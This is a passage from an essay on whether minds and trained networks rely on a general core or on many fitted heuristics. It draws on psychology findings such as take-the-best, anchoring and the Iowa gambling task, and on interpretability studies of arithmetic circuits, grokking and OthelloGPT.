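Part of this dispute is about the word "search". Vendrov applies it to programs that evaluate a large number of candidates. He thinks human problem-solvers might consider a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, which he wouldn't call very search-like, though Wentworth would. They also disagreed about what training produces. The discussion partly changed Vendrov's mind. He accepted that relaxation was a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, but he still rejected the argument from compactness. He wrote that if training favoured compact solutions, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance fell badly after about a factor of two.

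He also thought the argument about search that calls itself applied only to networks that could loop, which the leading language models of 2022 could not do. This part of his case is weaker now, because a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can, in effect, loop for thousands of steps. Researchers have also since found signs of search inside networks trained to play games. His point about budgets is still good, because even a planner that can consider a million plans depends mostly on whatever picked those million from the countless possible ones.

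The economist Robin Hanson made a broader argument for many tools in 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought a mind was a large collection of useful tools and knowledge, much like an economy, and that no single insight would replace the work of accumulating them. He expected progress to come from many small improvements by different groups. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, thought a small team might find a few deep insights into intelligence and build a machine that improved itself very quickly. He pointed out that only humans went to the moon, even though human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design.

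The record since then partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 fell by about a factor of three each year. They attribute such efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs, which is close to what Hanson expected. But Goldblum and colleagues describe how general neural networks replaced methods designed by hand for particular tasks, and how one design, the transformer, now handles text, images and tables. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a separate tool for every job. I think Yudkowsky was closer about the learning method and Hanson about how people would improve it. We can't infer from either point how a trained model organises what it has learned.

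### What a common factor in test scores shows

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed a common factor, g, for general intelligence. In a typical set of tests, g accounts for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's scores. A natural interpretation is that g measures a general core.

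But g describes how people differ rather than how a mind works, so a core that was identical in everyone would contribute nothing to g, however important it was. Test scores can also correlate without any core. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that if each test draws on a random selection of many small, independent abilities, the selections will overlap and the scores will correlate.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to follow a mathematics lesson, for instance, and may pick up new words there. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one ends up at its own natural level K plus a share m of the other:

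x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the two abilities is 2m ÷ (1 + m²). When m is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, which is well within the range psychologists find between real tests, even though the two abilities share no common cause. A statistician who looked only at the scores would find a general factor. Mutualism and Thomson's account may both be wrong about people, but they show that g is compatible with a mind made of many parts.

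AI models show a similar pattern. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for capability, and gave each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise as models improve. This lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues consider the method, known as benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolating progress. The method would be of little use if models' strengths in different subjects were unrelated.

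Scores on different benchmarks could also rise together without a common core, because a developer with more money can train a larger model on more data of every kind and work on coding, mathematics and science at the same time. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found one main dimension running through the scores and asked whether it came from skills that generalise well or from developers who push on every benchmark at once. He also found a second, smaller dimension. Models that scored high on it, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

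Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on only one subject and measuring how its performance in others changes. More correlations of this kind won't separate them. If a general core explains the common factor, performance in unrelated subjects should improve too, whereas it should stay roughly the same if the factor mostly reflects developers' budgets.

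## When a simple rule beats a fuller calculation

For statistical reasons, some simple rules are more accurate than the calculation they replace, even with unlimited time for the calculation. In route-finding, by contrast, a heuristic saves work without improving the answer, so anyone with enough time can do without it.

### Statistical bias and variance

Suppose a baker puts up a new sign and wants to know how many extra loaves a day she sells because of it. The true figure is 3, but sales also vary for other reasons, so each day's figure is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. The natural estimate is the sample mean, the average of the days she has recorded. She could also ignore her records and always answer 0, reasoning that signs rarely do much.

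Now imagine many bakers in the same position, each with her own few days of records. Any one baker's error splits into two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth)

The first part differs from baker to baker and averages out to zero. The second part is the statistical bias, which they all share. If we square the errors and average them over all the bakers, the product of the two parts drops out, leaving

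expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance

where the variance is the average square of the first part.

With four days of records, the sample mean is unbiased and has a variance of 10² ÷ 4, so its expected squared error is 25. Always answering 0 has a bias of −3 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 9. Halving the sample mean does slightly better, with an expected squared error of 8.5. Its bias of −1.5 contributes 2.25, and its variance, which is a quarter of the sample mean's, contributes 6.25.

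With 100 days of records, the error of the sample mean falls to 1, while the fixed answer is still 3 loaves out, an error of 9. The fixed answer beats the sample mean only for the first 11 days. Its advantage also depends on the true figure being small. If the sign sold 30 extra loaves a day, always answering 0 would have an error of 900.

A simple rule that wins because data are scarce becomes removable as data accumulate. More data makes no difference when the rule wins because computation is scarce, as in chess, where a player can already see everything relevant on the board but has difficulty working through the continuations. Faster computers help with that, but they may never help enough when the possibilities multiply with every extra step. Before predicting that a more capable system will drop a heuristic, we need to know whether the heuristic was useful because data were scarce or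 because computation was.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the bias-variance decomposition to explain why simple rules work for people, and researchers now also apply it to the mistakes of AI models. (When the task is to predict a new observation, the error has a third term, noise, which no method can reduce.) In one example, they fitted curves of different flexibility to samples of 30 noisy readings from an invented temperature record whose true shape is a cubic curve. A quadratic can't match a cubic, so it is always biased, whereas a curve of degree 10 can match it perfectly. The quadratic still made better predictions, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise in each sample.

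### One good reason

Gigerenzer and his colleagues study fast and frugal heuristics, which use little computation and little of the available information. The best known is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more people. It relies on yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, out of the pairs that differ on it. Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that differs between the two cities, and picks the city it favours.

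In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule against multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives each cue a weight and adds them up. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues for and against each option without weighting them. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices, fitting each method to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest.

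Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the average accuracy of regression and two simple heuristics, take-the-best and tallying. On data the methods had already seen, regression was right 77 per cent of the time, take-the-best 75 and tallying 73. On new data, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 and regression 68. Take-the-best looked up an average of only 2.4 cues out of 7.7. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess its accuracy before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that it would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

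The contest included something close to a removal test. A version of the rule that checked its cues in random order got 65 per cent of new cases right, about six points fewer than the ordered version. But when Gigerenzer and Brighton refined the ordering to allow for the overlap between each cue and the earlier ones, the rule's accuracy on the city problem fell to about that of the machine-learning methods they had compared it with. They then ran the simple and refined versions in two artificial worlds where they knew the truth. The simple version did better in one and worse in the other. It had no statistical bias in either world, and the difference came almost entirely from variance. The article's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, is therefore slightly misleading about its main example.

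Three points is a small margin, and the contest suited the simple rule. Regression received only yes-or-no versions of the cues, as Collins points out in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of the book that reported the contest. When regression could use the actual quantities, it tied with take-the-best at 76 per cent. Bayesian networks, which take far more computation, beat take-the-best by three points. Only two of the data sets had more than 100 examples, and many had between 10 and 30.

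House-price data show the same crossover as the baker's records. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalyzed one of the 20 data sets, in which the task was to say which of two houses had sold for more. Take-the-best did better when the methods learned from 20 pairs of houses, and regression did better when they learned from 100.

These rules are more flexible than they look. A fielder can catch a ball that is already high in the air by watching it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant, without estimating wind, spin or distance. That rule fails if the ball is still rising, but the fielder only has to change the rule's last part and run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. Gigerenzer and Brighton think people build many heuristics by recombining such parts. This partly answers Ruthenis's objection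 that a fixed set of routines will eventually be inadequate. But something has to choose the parts, and Gigerenzer and Brighton say researchers are far from fully understanding how the mind does this.

### Splitting the money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money between investments, given their expected returns and how they move together. For his own retirement savings, he used a simpler rule and divided the money equally between the available funds, so that each of N funds got 1/N.

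*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. In the main test, each model chose a new portfolio every month, using the previous ten years of monthly returns. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much that excess return fluctuates), another measure of risk-adjusted return, and the amount of trading required.

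An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), explains the failure with two investments that both return 8 per cent a year on average, carry the same risk and move almost exactly together. The best division is half and half. But suppose an investor slightly misjudges the first and expects it to return 9 per cent. The optimising formula then treats this small error as a huge opportunity. It puts 635 per cent of the money into the first investment and funds this by betting 535 per cent against the second.

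DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the basic optimising model would need before it could be expected to beat the equal split. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 investments and more than 500 years for 50. Enough data would in principle make the equal split removable, like the baker's fixed answer, but no market stays the same for 250 years, so the simple rule remains competitive in practice.

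*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. On a set of American industries, the basic optimising model would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 with advance knowledge of the returns. With only past data, its ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for the equal split. On another set, which grouped companies by size and by how cheap their shares were, the model beat the equal split by 0.42 to 0.19. More models than in the original study beat the equal split on at least one data set, but none beat it on all of them. Li similarly found that 13 strategies reputed to beat the equal split significantly outperformed it in no more than a tenth of 6,000 sampled data sets.

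This is good evidence that the equal split is hard to replace. It is weaker evidence that investors should ignore what they know, because an investor who could tell in advance which markets suited the optimising model would do much better than one who always used the same method.

### Turning information down instead of off

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind can do better with a toolbox of specialised heuristics than with one general method. Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules sometimes beat regression, but dispute that this supports the conclusion. They argue that regression is a poor stand-in for a general reasoner because it uses no prior knowledge and bases its estimates entirely on the data, even when there are few.

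They put the two on a single scale. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the data. A well-known variation, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large weights:

total to minimise = squared error on the data + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ is equivalent to strengthening a prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows whether each cue counts for or against an option, and then let the prior become infinitely strong. All the weights shrink towards zero and become equal in size. Choosing between two options depends only on the weights' relative sizes, so the method turns into tallying. A second model, whose prior plays down the overlaps between cues, turns into take-the-best in the same way.

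Tallying is therefore equivalent to Bayesian learning with a prior, or starting belief, so strong that no data could change it. For both models, priors of intermediate strength gave the best results on all 20 data sets. These priors reduce the influence of the data without eliminating it.

The baker's estimate works in the same way. She can multiply the sample mean by any number c. If c is 0 she always answers 0, and if c is 1 she takes her records at face value. The error is smallest when

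c = 3² ÷ (3² + 100/n)

where n is the number of days. For four days, c is about 0.26 and the error is about 6.6, which beats both extremes and the half-and-half compromise. For 100 days, c is 0.9. The best value is never exactly 0 or 1, however many days she records.

The reply refutes the strong claim that ignoring information is better than any way of using it, but it weakens the case for heuristics less than it might seem to. The baker can calculate the best c only if she already knows that the true figure is 3. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by testing each prior on new cases, whereas a real learner would have to choose one beforehand. They also set aside how much computation the models need, and they say that people may use heuristics because the intermediate models are too hard to compute. The result does show that these rules are accurate because of the expectation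 built into them. A general learner with the same expectation could drop the rule and do slightly better, but without the expectation it would do worse until it had much more data.

### Anchoring as a sensible place to stop

Computation is the other scarce resource, and psychologists have adapted Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to take account of it in people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic h for a situation as the one that maximises

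E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and effort]

where h can be any heuristic that the person's brain is able to run. A mind that works this way is resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths don't suggest that people do this sum before each decision. They think evolution, childhood development and experience have already found good rules for most situations, so people rarely have to discover one on the spot.

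Their approach gives an unusual explanation of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a starting number. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune land on a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. Their estimates were higher when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from the starting number but stop too soon.

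*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), by Falk Lieder and three co-authors, argues that it can be right to stop refining an estimate early. In their model, a person repeatedly makes a small random change to the estimate and tends to keep the change if the new value seems more plausible. Each change takes time, so the best number of changes is small.

A simplified version shows why this leaves a bias. Suppose the starting number is 40 too high, each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and the penalty is 1 for each unit of error and 3 for each adjustment. The total penalty is 10 + 6 = 16 after two adjustments, 5 + 9 = 14 after three, and 2.5 + 12 = 14.5 after four. The best policy is to stop after three, with an estimate that is 5 too high. If the penalty per adjustment is only 1, it is best to make five and end up 1.25 too high. If it is 8, it is best to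 make two and end up 10 too high.

The theory therefore predicts that anchoring should shrink when people lose little by thinking longer or lose a lot by being wrong. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether the subjects or the experimenters supplied the starting number. Earlier research is mostly consistent with this. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol all make people adjust less. Paying for accuracy reduces anchoring when people supply their own starting number, as when Americans asked about the boiling point of water on Everest begin at 212°F. Payment has usually not reduced anchoring when the experimenter supplies the number, perhaps because people then often don't know which way to adjust.

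If this explanation is right, the adjustment rule is load-bearing for a person in a hurry, and the time it saves is worth the bias. Starting from a number spun on a wheel of fortune is harder to defend. Lieder and his colleagues reply that in ordinary conversation, a number in a question is usually a clue to the answer. Language models show anchoring too, although they don't run short of time in quite the way people do.

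The approach is also very flexible. If people depart from the predicted optimum, a researcher can revise the assumed costs and try again, and Lieder and Griffiths include this step in their method. They describe resource rationality as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also cite experiments in which people clearly depart from the optimum. When judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people gather more evidence than would earn them the most in the time available.

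### Do abler people have fewer biases?

If biases were faults attached to a general core, people with more general ability should have fewer of them. Keith Stanovich and Richard West spent years testing this on university students, mostly using the SAT, the American college entrance test, to measure ability. Their 2000 article, *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, reported moderate correlations between SAT scores and correct answers on several classic reasoning problems. But on some base-rate problems, the students who followed Bayes' rule had no more general ability than those who ignored it.

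In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found that more able students showed many biases about as strongly as other students. These included anchoring, neglect of base rates and the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. They also included framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost, and myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments by whether they support one's own opinion.

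Four biases did track ability:

- Belief bias means accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. "All living things need water; roses need water; so roses are living things" is an example.
- Denominator neglect leads people to prefer 8 winning marbles in a tray of 100 to 1 in a tray of 10.
- In probability matching, someone who knows that a light is red 70 per cent of the time guesses red 70 per cent of the time. This gives 58 per cent correct, while always guessing red gives 70.
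- Matching bias is the habit of testing a rule by checking only the items that the rule mentions.

Most tasks in the second group give subjects all the information they need to notice the mistake. But in the framing experiments, each student saw only one version of the question and had no reason to suspect that a different wording would have changed their answer. When the same person sees both versions, people with higher ability are somewhat more consistent. Stanovich and West argue that avoiding a bias takes knowledge of the right rule, a reason to doubt the first answer, and enough mental capacity to suppress that answer while working out a better one. Ability helps most with the third, so it makes little difference when people have no reason to doubt their first answer.

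This looks like a heuristic combined with a check. More able people seem to have much the same first responses as others but to be better at correcting them when they notice a problem. The anchoring result doesn't fit the resource-rational account well, because people who think faster should be able to make more adjustments. However, Lieder and his co-authors cite evidence that people who know more about the quantity anchor less, and that people who enjoy thinking adjust more. Knowledge and inclination may matter more here than raw ability.

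Later studies that gave each person several bias tests broadly support the division. Predrag Teovanović and colleagues (2015) measured seven biases, including anchoring, hindsight bias and overconfidence. The biases were only weakly related to one another, and intelligence explained little of how much people differed in them. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2023) tested 331 people and used a statistical method that reduces the effect of unreliable measurement. They found a common factor behind some but not all of the rationality tests. It correlated strongly with general intelligence, at 0.54, so the 2008 results probably understate how much ability helps overall.

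So biases don't all fade together as ability rises, which counts against the simplest version of the core picture. But these studies cover a narrow range of ability, especially when the subjects are university students. A bias that doesn't change across that range might still disappear in a much more capable mind.

### A removal test in people

Brain damage sometimes provides a removal test that no experimenter could carry out. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often do normally on intelligence tests but make disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships. Antonio Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that experience attaches bodily feelings to options, and that these feelings steer people away from bad choices before they have reasoned about them. Such feelings would work as a heuristic.

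Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to test such patients. The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Every card in the other two decks pays only $50, but losses total $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while the patients continued to prefer the decks that lost money.

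In a second experiment, in 1997, the researchers measured how much players' palms sweated before each choice and periodically stopped the game to ask the players what they thought was going on. Ten healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from the bad decks, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. None of the six patients developed this sweating response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

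Taken at face value, this is very good evidence for the view that heuristics are load-bearing. The patients' general reasoning was intact, and in three cases it led them to the right answer, but it couldn't make up for what they had lost.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this in 2004. They thought the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew, so they gave healthy players the same game and asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices, so the game doesn't show that feelings guide people before conscious knowledge does. Even among these healthy players, some knew which decks were best but didn't choose accordingly.

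Maia and McClelland tested no patients, so they still had to explain why patients do badly. They pointed out that the bad decks look better at first, because the larger payments come before the heavy losses. Players come to prefer the bad decks and then have to reverse that preference, which the patients' brain damage may make difficult. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. They could evidently still learn which decks to avoid, so the damage had probably removed their ability to give up a learned response once it stopped working.

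## Heuristics found inside trained networks

Brain injuries are crude removal tests because each one damages a whole region and no two patients are alike. Researchers can test artificial networks much more precisely by switching off chosen parts, measuring the damage, switching them back on and trying others, thousands of times. Several teams have used such tests to find out whether trained networks rely on one general method or on many fitted rules. Arithmetic suits these tests because everyone agrees on the right answers and there is an exact general method, which children learn at school.

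### One subtraction, step by step

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models and reported mainly on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The models had no special training in arithmetic and had to answer without writing out any steps. The study is dated, since current models are far more capable, but it shows in unusual detail how a network works out a sum.

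The running example is "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B receives this as four units, or tokens: the first number, the minus sign, the second number and the equals sign. Each token gets its own long list of numbers, which passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and neurons then work on each list separately. A neuron becomes active when the list contains a certain pattern, and then adds something to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the equals sign into a score for every possible next token and answers with the highest-scoring one.

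To find the parts that mattered, the team ran the model on an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded its internal activity. They then ran "226 − 68 =" and swapped in the recorded activity of one part at a time. If a swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, they counted that part as important. Only a few attention heads were important, and each copied a number or the minus sign to the equals sign's position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer, which the team could not read reliably from the model's activity before about layer 16.

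Researchers call the parts that perform a task its circuit. To check that they had found the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues held everything outside it at its average activity over many arithmetic problems, so the rest of the network carried no information about this particular one. They then calculated

faithfulness = (s(circuit) − s(nothing)) ÷ (s(everything) − s(nothing))

where s is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, and the brackets name the parts that are working normally. For problems the model gets right, s(everything) is 1. If s(nothing) were 0.2 and s(circuit) were 0.968, the faithfulness would be 0.768 ÷ 0.8 = 0.96, which is the average the team found. This is not quite the same as solving 96 per cent of the problems, because a right answer that comes a close second also gets a high score.

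The circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5 per cent, in each of the later layers. The team plotted when each neuron was active. One neuron in layer 24 responded strongly to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, when the answer left a certain remainder, when the digits fitted a pattern or when the two numbers were the same. Some depended on only one of the two numbers, and these often supplied information to later layers rather than favouring particular answers.

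A made-up example with three rules shows how such weak preferences can produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every number ending in 8, and a third adds a point to every number that leaves 2 when divided by 3. After the first two rules, 158, 168 and 178 are tied at two points. Only 158 gets a third point, because it is the only one of them that leaves 2 when divided by 3. The rules reach this answer without using the method children learn for subtraction, which involves borrowing from the tens column.

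### Taking the rules out

Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to compare neurons with a list of such rules. For each of the four operations, it matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule. The team then switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on problems that didn't.

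The loss was only partial, partly because the rules overlap. In the invented example, losing the third rule would leave a three-way tie, but the model would still answer correctly if a fourth rule favoured numbers from 140 to 160. The team therefore removed several rules at once. For each problem, they identified the rules that applied and switched off the neurons that best fitted them. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer cut the accuracy of the language model Pythia-6.9B almost to zero, while switching off as many other important neurons did much less damage.

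The same thing happened at every training checkpoint the team tested, starting with the first that was reasonably good at arithmetic. The final set of rules built up gradually, and the team found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The team had expected to find that the model had too few rules for the problems it got wrong.

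These losses alone don't show that the model lacks an algorithm, since cutting wires in a pocket calculator would also ruin its arithmetic. The pattern of the damage is better evidence, because each removal mostly affected the problems that fitted the rule being removed. The team didn't test whether the damaged models could recover with retraining.

The word "heuristic" is also questionable here. Researchers chose the categories after looking at plots, and they counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped with that rule by 60 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this may impose human concepts on the network. They also note that Llama3-8B receives numbers such as 226 as single tokens, whereas the school method needs separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something different. A neuron that responds to subtraction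 problems with answers between 150 and 180 must already be sensitive to the difference between the two numbers in the problem. Some rough subtraction has happened by that point, so the rules are less like unrelated tricks than they first appear.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as computer code and in words. A common set of neurons did much of the computation in all three forms. This suggests that the rules are not superficial ones that work for "226 − 68 =" but fail on the same problem in a story about apples. Accuracy still varied with the form. On multiplication, Llama3-8B got 97 per cent right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words.

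The team then took problems that a model had solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. By that stage the activity of the shared neurons probably contains most of the answer, which makes the high success rate less surprising. Still, the rules evidently work across different ways of writing a problem, so a model can reuse a bag of heuristics much as it would reuse a general method.

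### Adding on a clock face

A much smaller network learned a single exact method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 came to 13 instead of 126.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how the network first memorised its examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

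When Nanda's team examined the network, they found that it was using trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle, so that 113 steps make a full turn, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It can then combine two angles x and y with a formula from school mathematics:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

A matching formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b by

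cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

The number k is how many times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The right answer always scores 1, but a single value of k doesn't clearly separate it from every wrong answer. When k is 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998. When k is 40, the same answer scores −0.61, but an answer that is wrong by 48 scores 0.998. If we add the two scores, the right answer gets 2, the answer that is wrong by one gets 0.39, and the answer that is wrong by 48 gets 0.11. The network that Nanda's team studied added the scores for five values of k.

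Each circle is therefore unreliable alone, like each of Llama's rules. But one short formula describes all five circles and works for all 12,769 sums in the table, while nobody has found a comparably short description of Llama's rules.

Nanda's team also ran removal tests during training, switching off either the trigonometric circuit or everything else. The circuit formed while the network was still producing its training answers from memory, but accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as training removed the memorised answers. Once the network had a general method, the memorised answers were removable and also hindered its performance on new sums, as the core picture predicts.

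### One method or many?

Language models that add ordinary numbers seem to fall somewhere in between. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is about 92. Others work out that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. The first two results would be enough on their own, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. An estimate can be wrong by up to 4 either way and still lead to the right answer if the last digit is correct.

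*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified method. According to the paper, language models arrange numbers along a kind of spiral and add them using a version of the clock method. A number's position along the spiral gives its rough size, and its position around each turn gives information such as the last digit.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because a rule that responds to answers ending in 8 is equivalent to a detector for one point on a circle with ten positions. A neuron that Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a heuristic might therefore be one small part of a trigonometric method. Switching it off would mainly damage the sums that depend on that point, so damage limited to certain problems doesn't rule out a shared method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular patterns contribute to the answer,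 but argue that many other kinds of rule do too. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes the question as open.

### The rules of a board game, one case at a time

OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, raises the same problem in a simpler setting. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. OthelloGPT received only lists of moves, without a board or the rules. Researchers could still read the contents of every square from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. OthelloGPT therefore has a model of the board and uses it to predict moves.

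*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how the network builds this model. Under one rule, when a player has just moved at A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, the network shifts its estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4. The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The mathematical result on world models left open whether an agent's model would be a single simulation or a collection of separate heuristics. OthelloGPT's model appears to be mostly a collection of heuristics, yet it is accurate enough for the network to play from.

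The network then has to find the legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Neurons in three layers detect about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off one of the neurons that raise a move's probability lowered that probability by only 1.5 per cent on average and hardly affected other moves. Neurons in the last layer mostly lower a move's probability, so switching one off made its move more likely. Another group of neurons responds to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners and edges usually become available late in the game.

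A complete list of arrangements is the rule for legal moves written out case by case, so the arrangement detectors aren't really heuristics. One commenter on the report observed that a programmer would write this check as a short loop, but a machine running every step of the loop at once would look like a mass of unrelated local checks. By this argument, researchers can mistake a neat algorithm that runs in parallel for a bag of heuristics.

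The rules for updating the board are better candidates for load-bearing heuristics. The obvious way to track a game is to update the board after each move, which can take 60 sequential steps, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers. Several commenters doubted that any neater method would fit in eight layers, although chess networks show signs of looking ahead within a similar limit. If the commenters are right, approximate rules of some kind are load-bearing for a network of this shape. A network with more layers, or one that could write down the position after each move, might not need such rules. But according to the report, OthelloGPT may have learned a compact algorithm as well as the heuristics, and it is much larger than the task requires, which leaves plenty of room for special cases.

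### When training produces a single method

The clock network had several advantages. It learned one task with an exact solution, and a single layer could carry out the multiplications in that solution's trigonometric formulas. Training also continued long after the network had learned its examples perfectly. Most importantly, the researchers penalised large weights, as ridge regression does. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another. Thousands of separately stored answers need more total weight than one circuit that produces them all, so once both exist, the penalty favours the circuit. Nanda's team saw grokking only when they used such a penalty.

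A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. A rule that gets the last digit right immediately improves the model's predictions, even if the other digits are wrong, and further rules can then correct those. Replacing all these rules with an exact method might make the model worse before it got better. Beckmann and Queloz add that little in the design or training of language models limits how many mechanisms they acquire. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that models may become stuck with simple strategies they learned early.

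This bears on the disagreement between Wentworth and Vendrov about whether training favours compact solutions. The clock network shows that it can, but that network was trained for a long time with a penalty on large weights. Llama3-8B and Pythia-6.9B did not learn such compact solutions.

Some evidence suggests that larger models share more of their circuitry between tasks. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The amount of shared circuitry increased with model size. In arithmetic, however, Nikankin and colleagues found a similar bag of heuristics in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the smaller one. Naganna and colleagues' 2026 study only tested models with up to 8 billion. The leading commercial models are closed to outside researchers,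 so we can learn little about them from these removal tests.

### Where human-like answers come from

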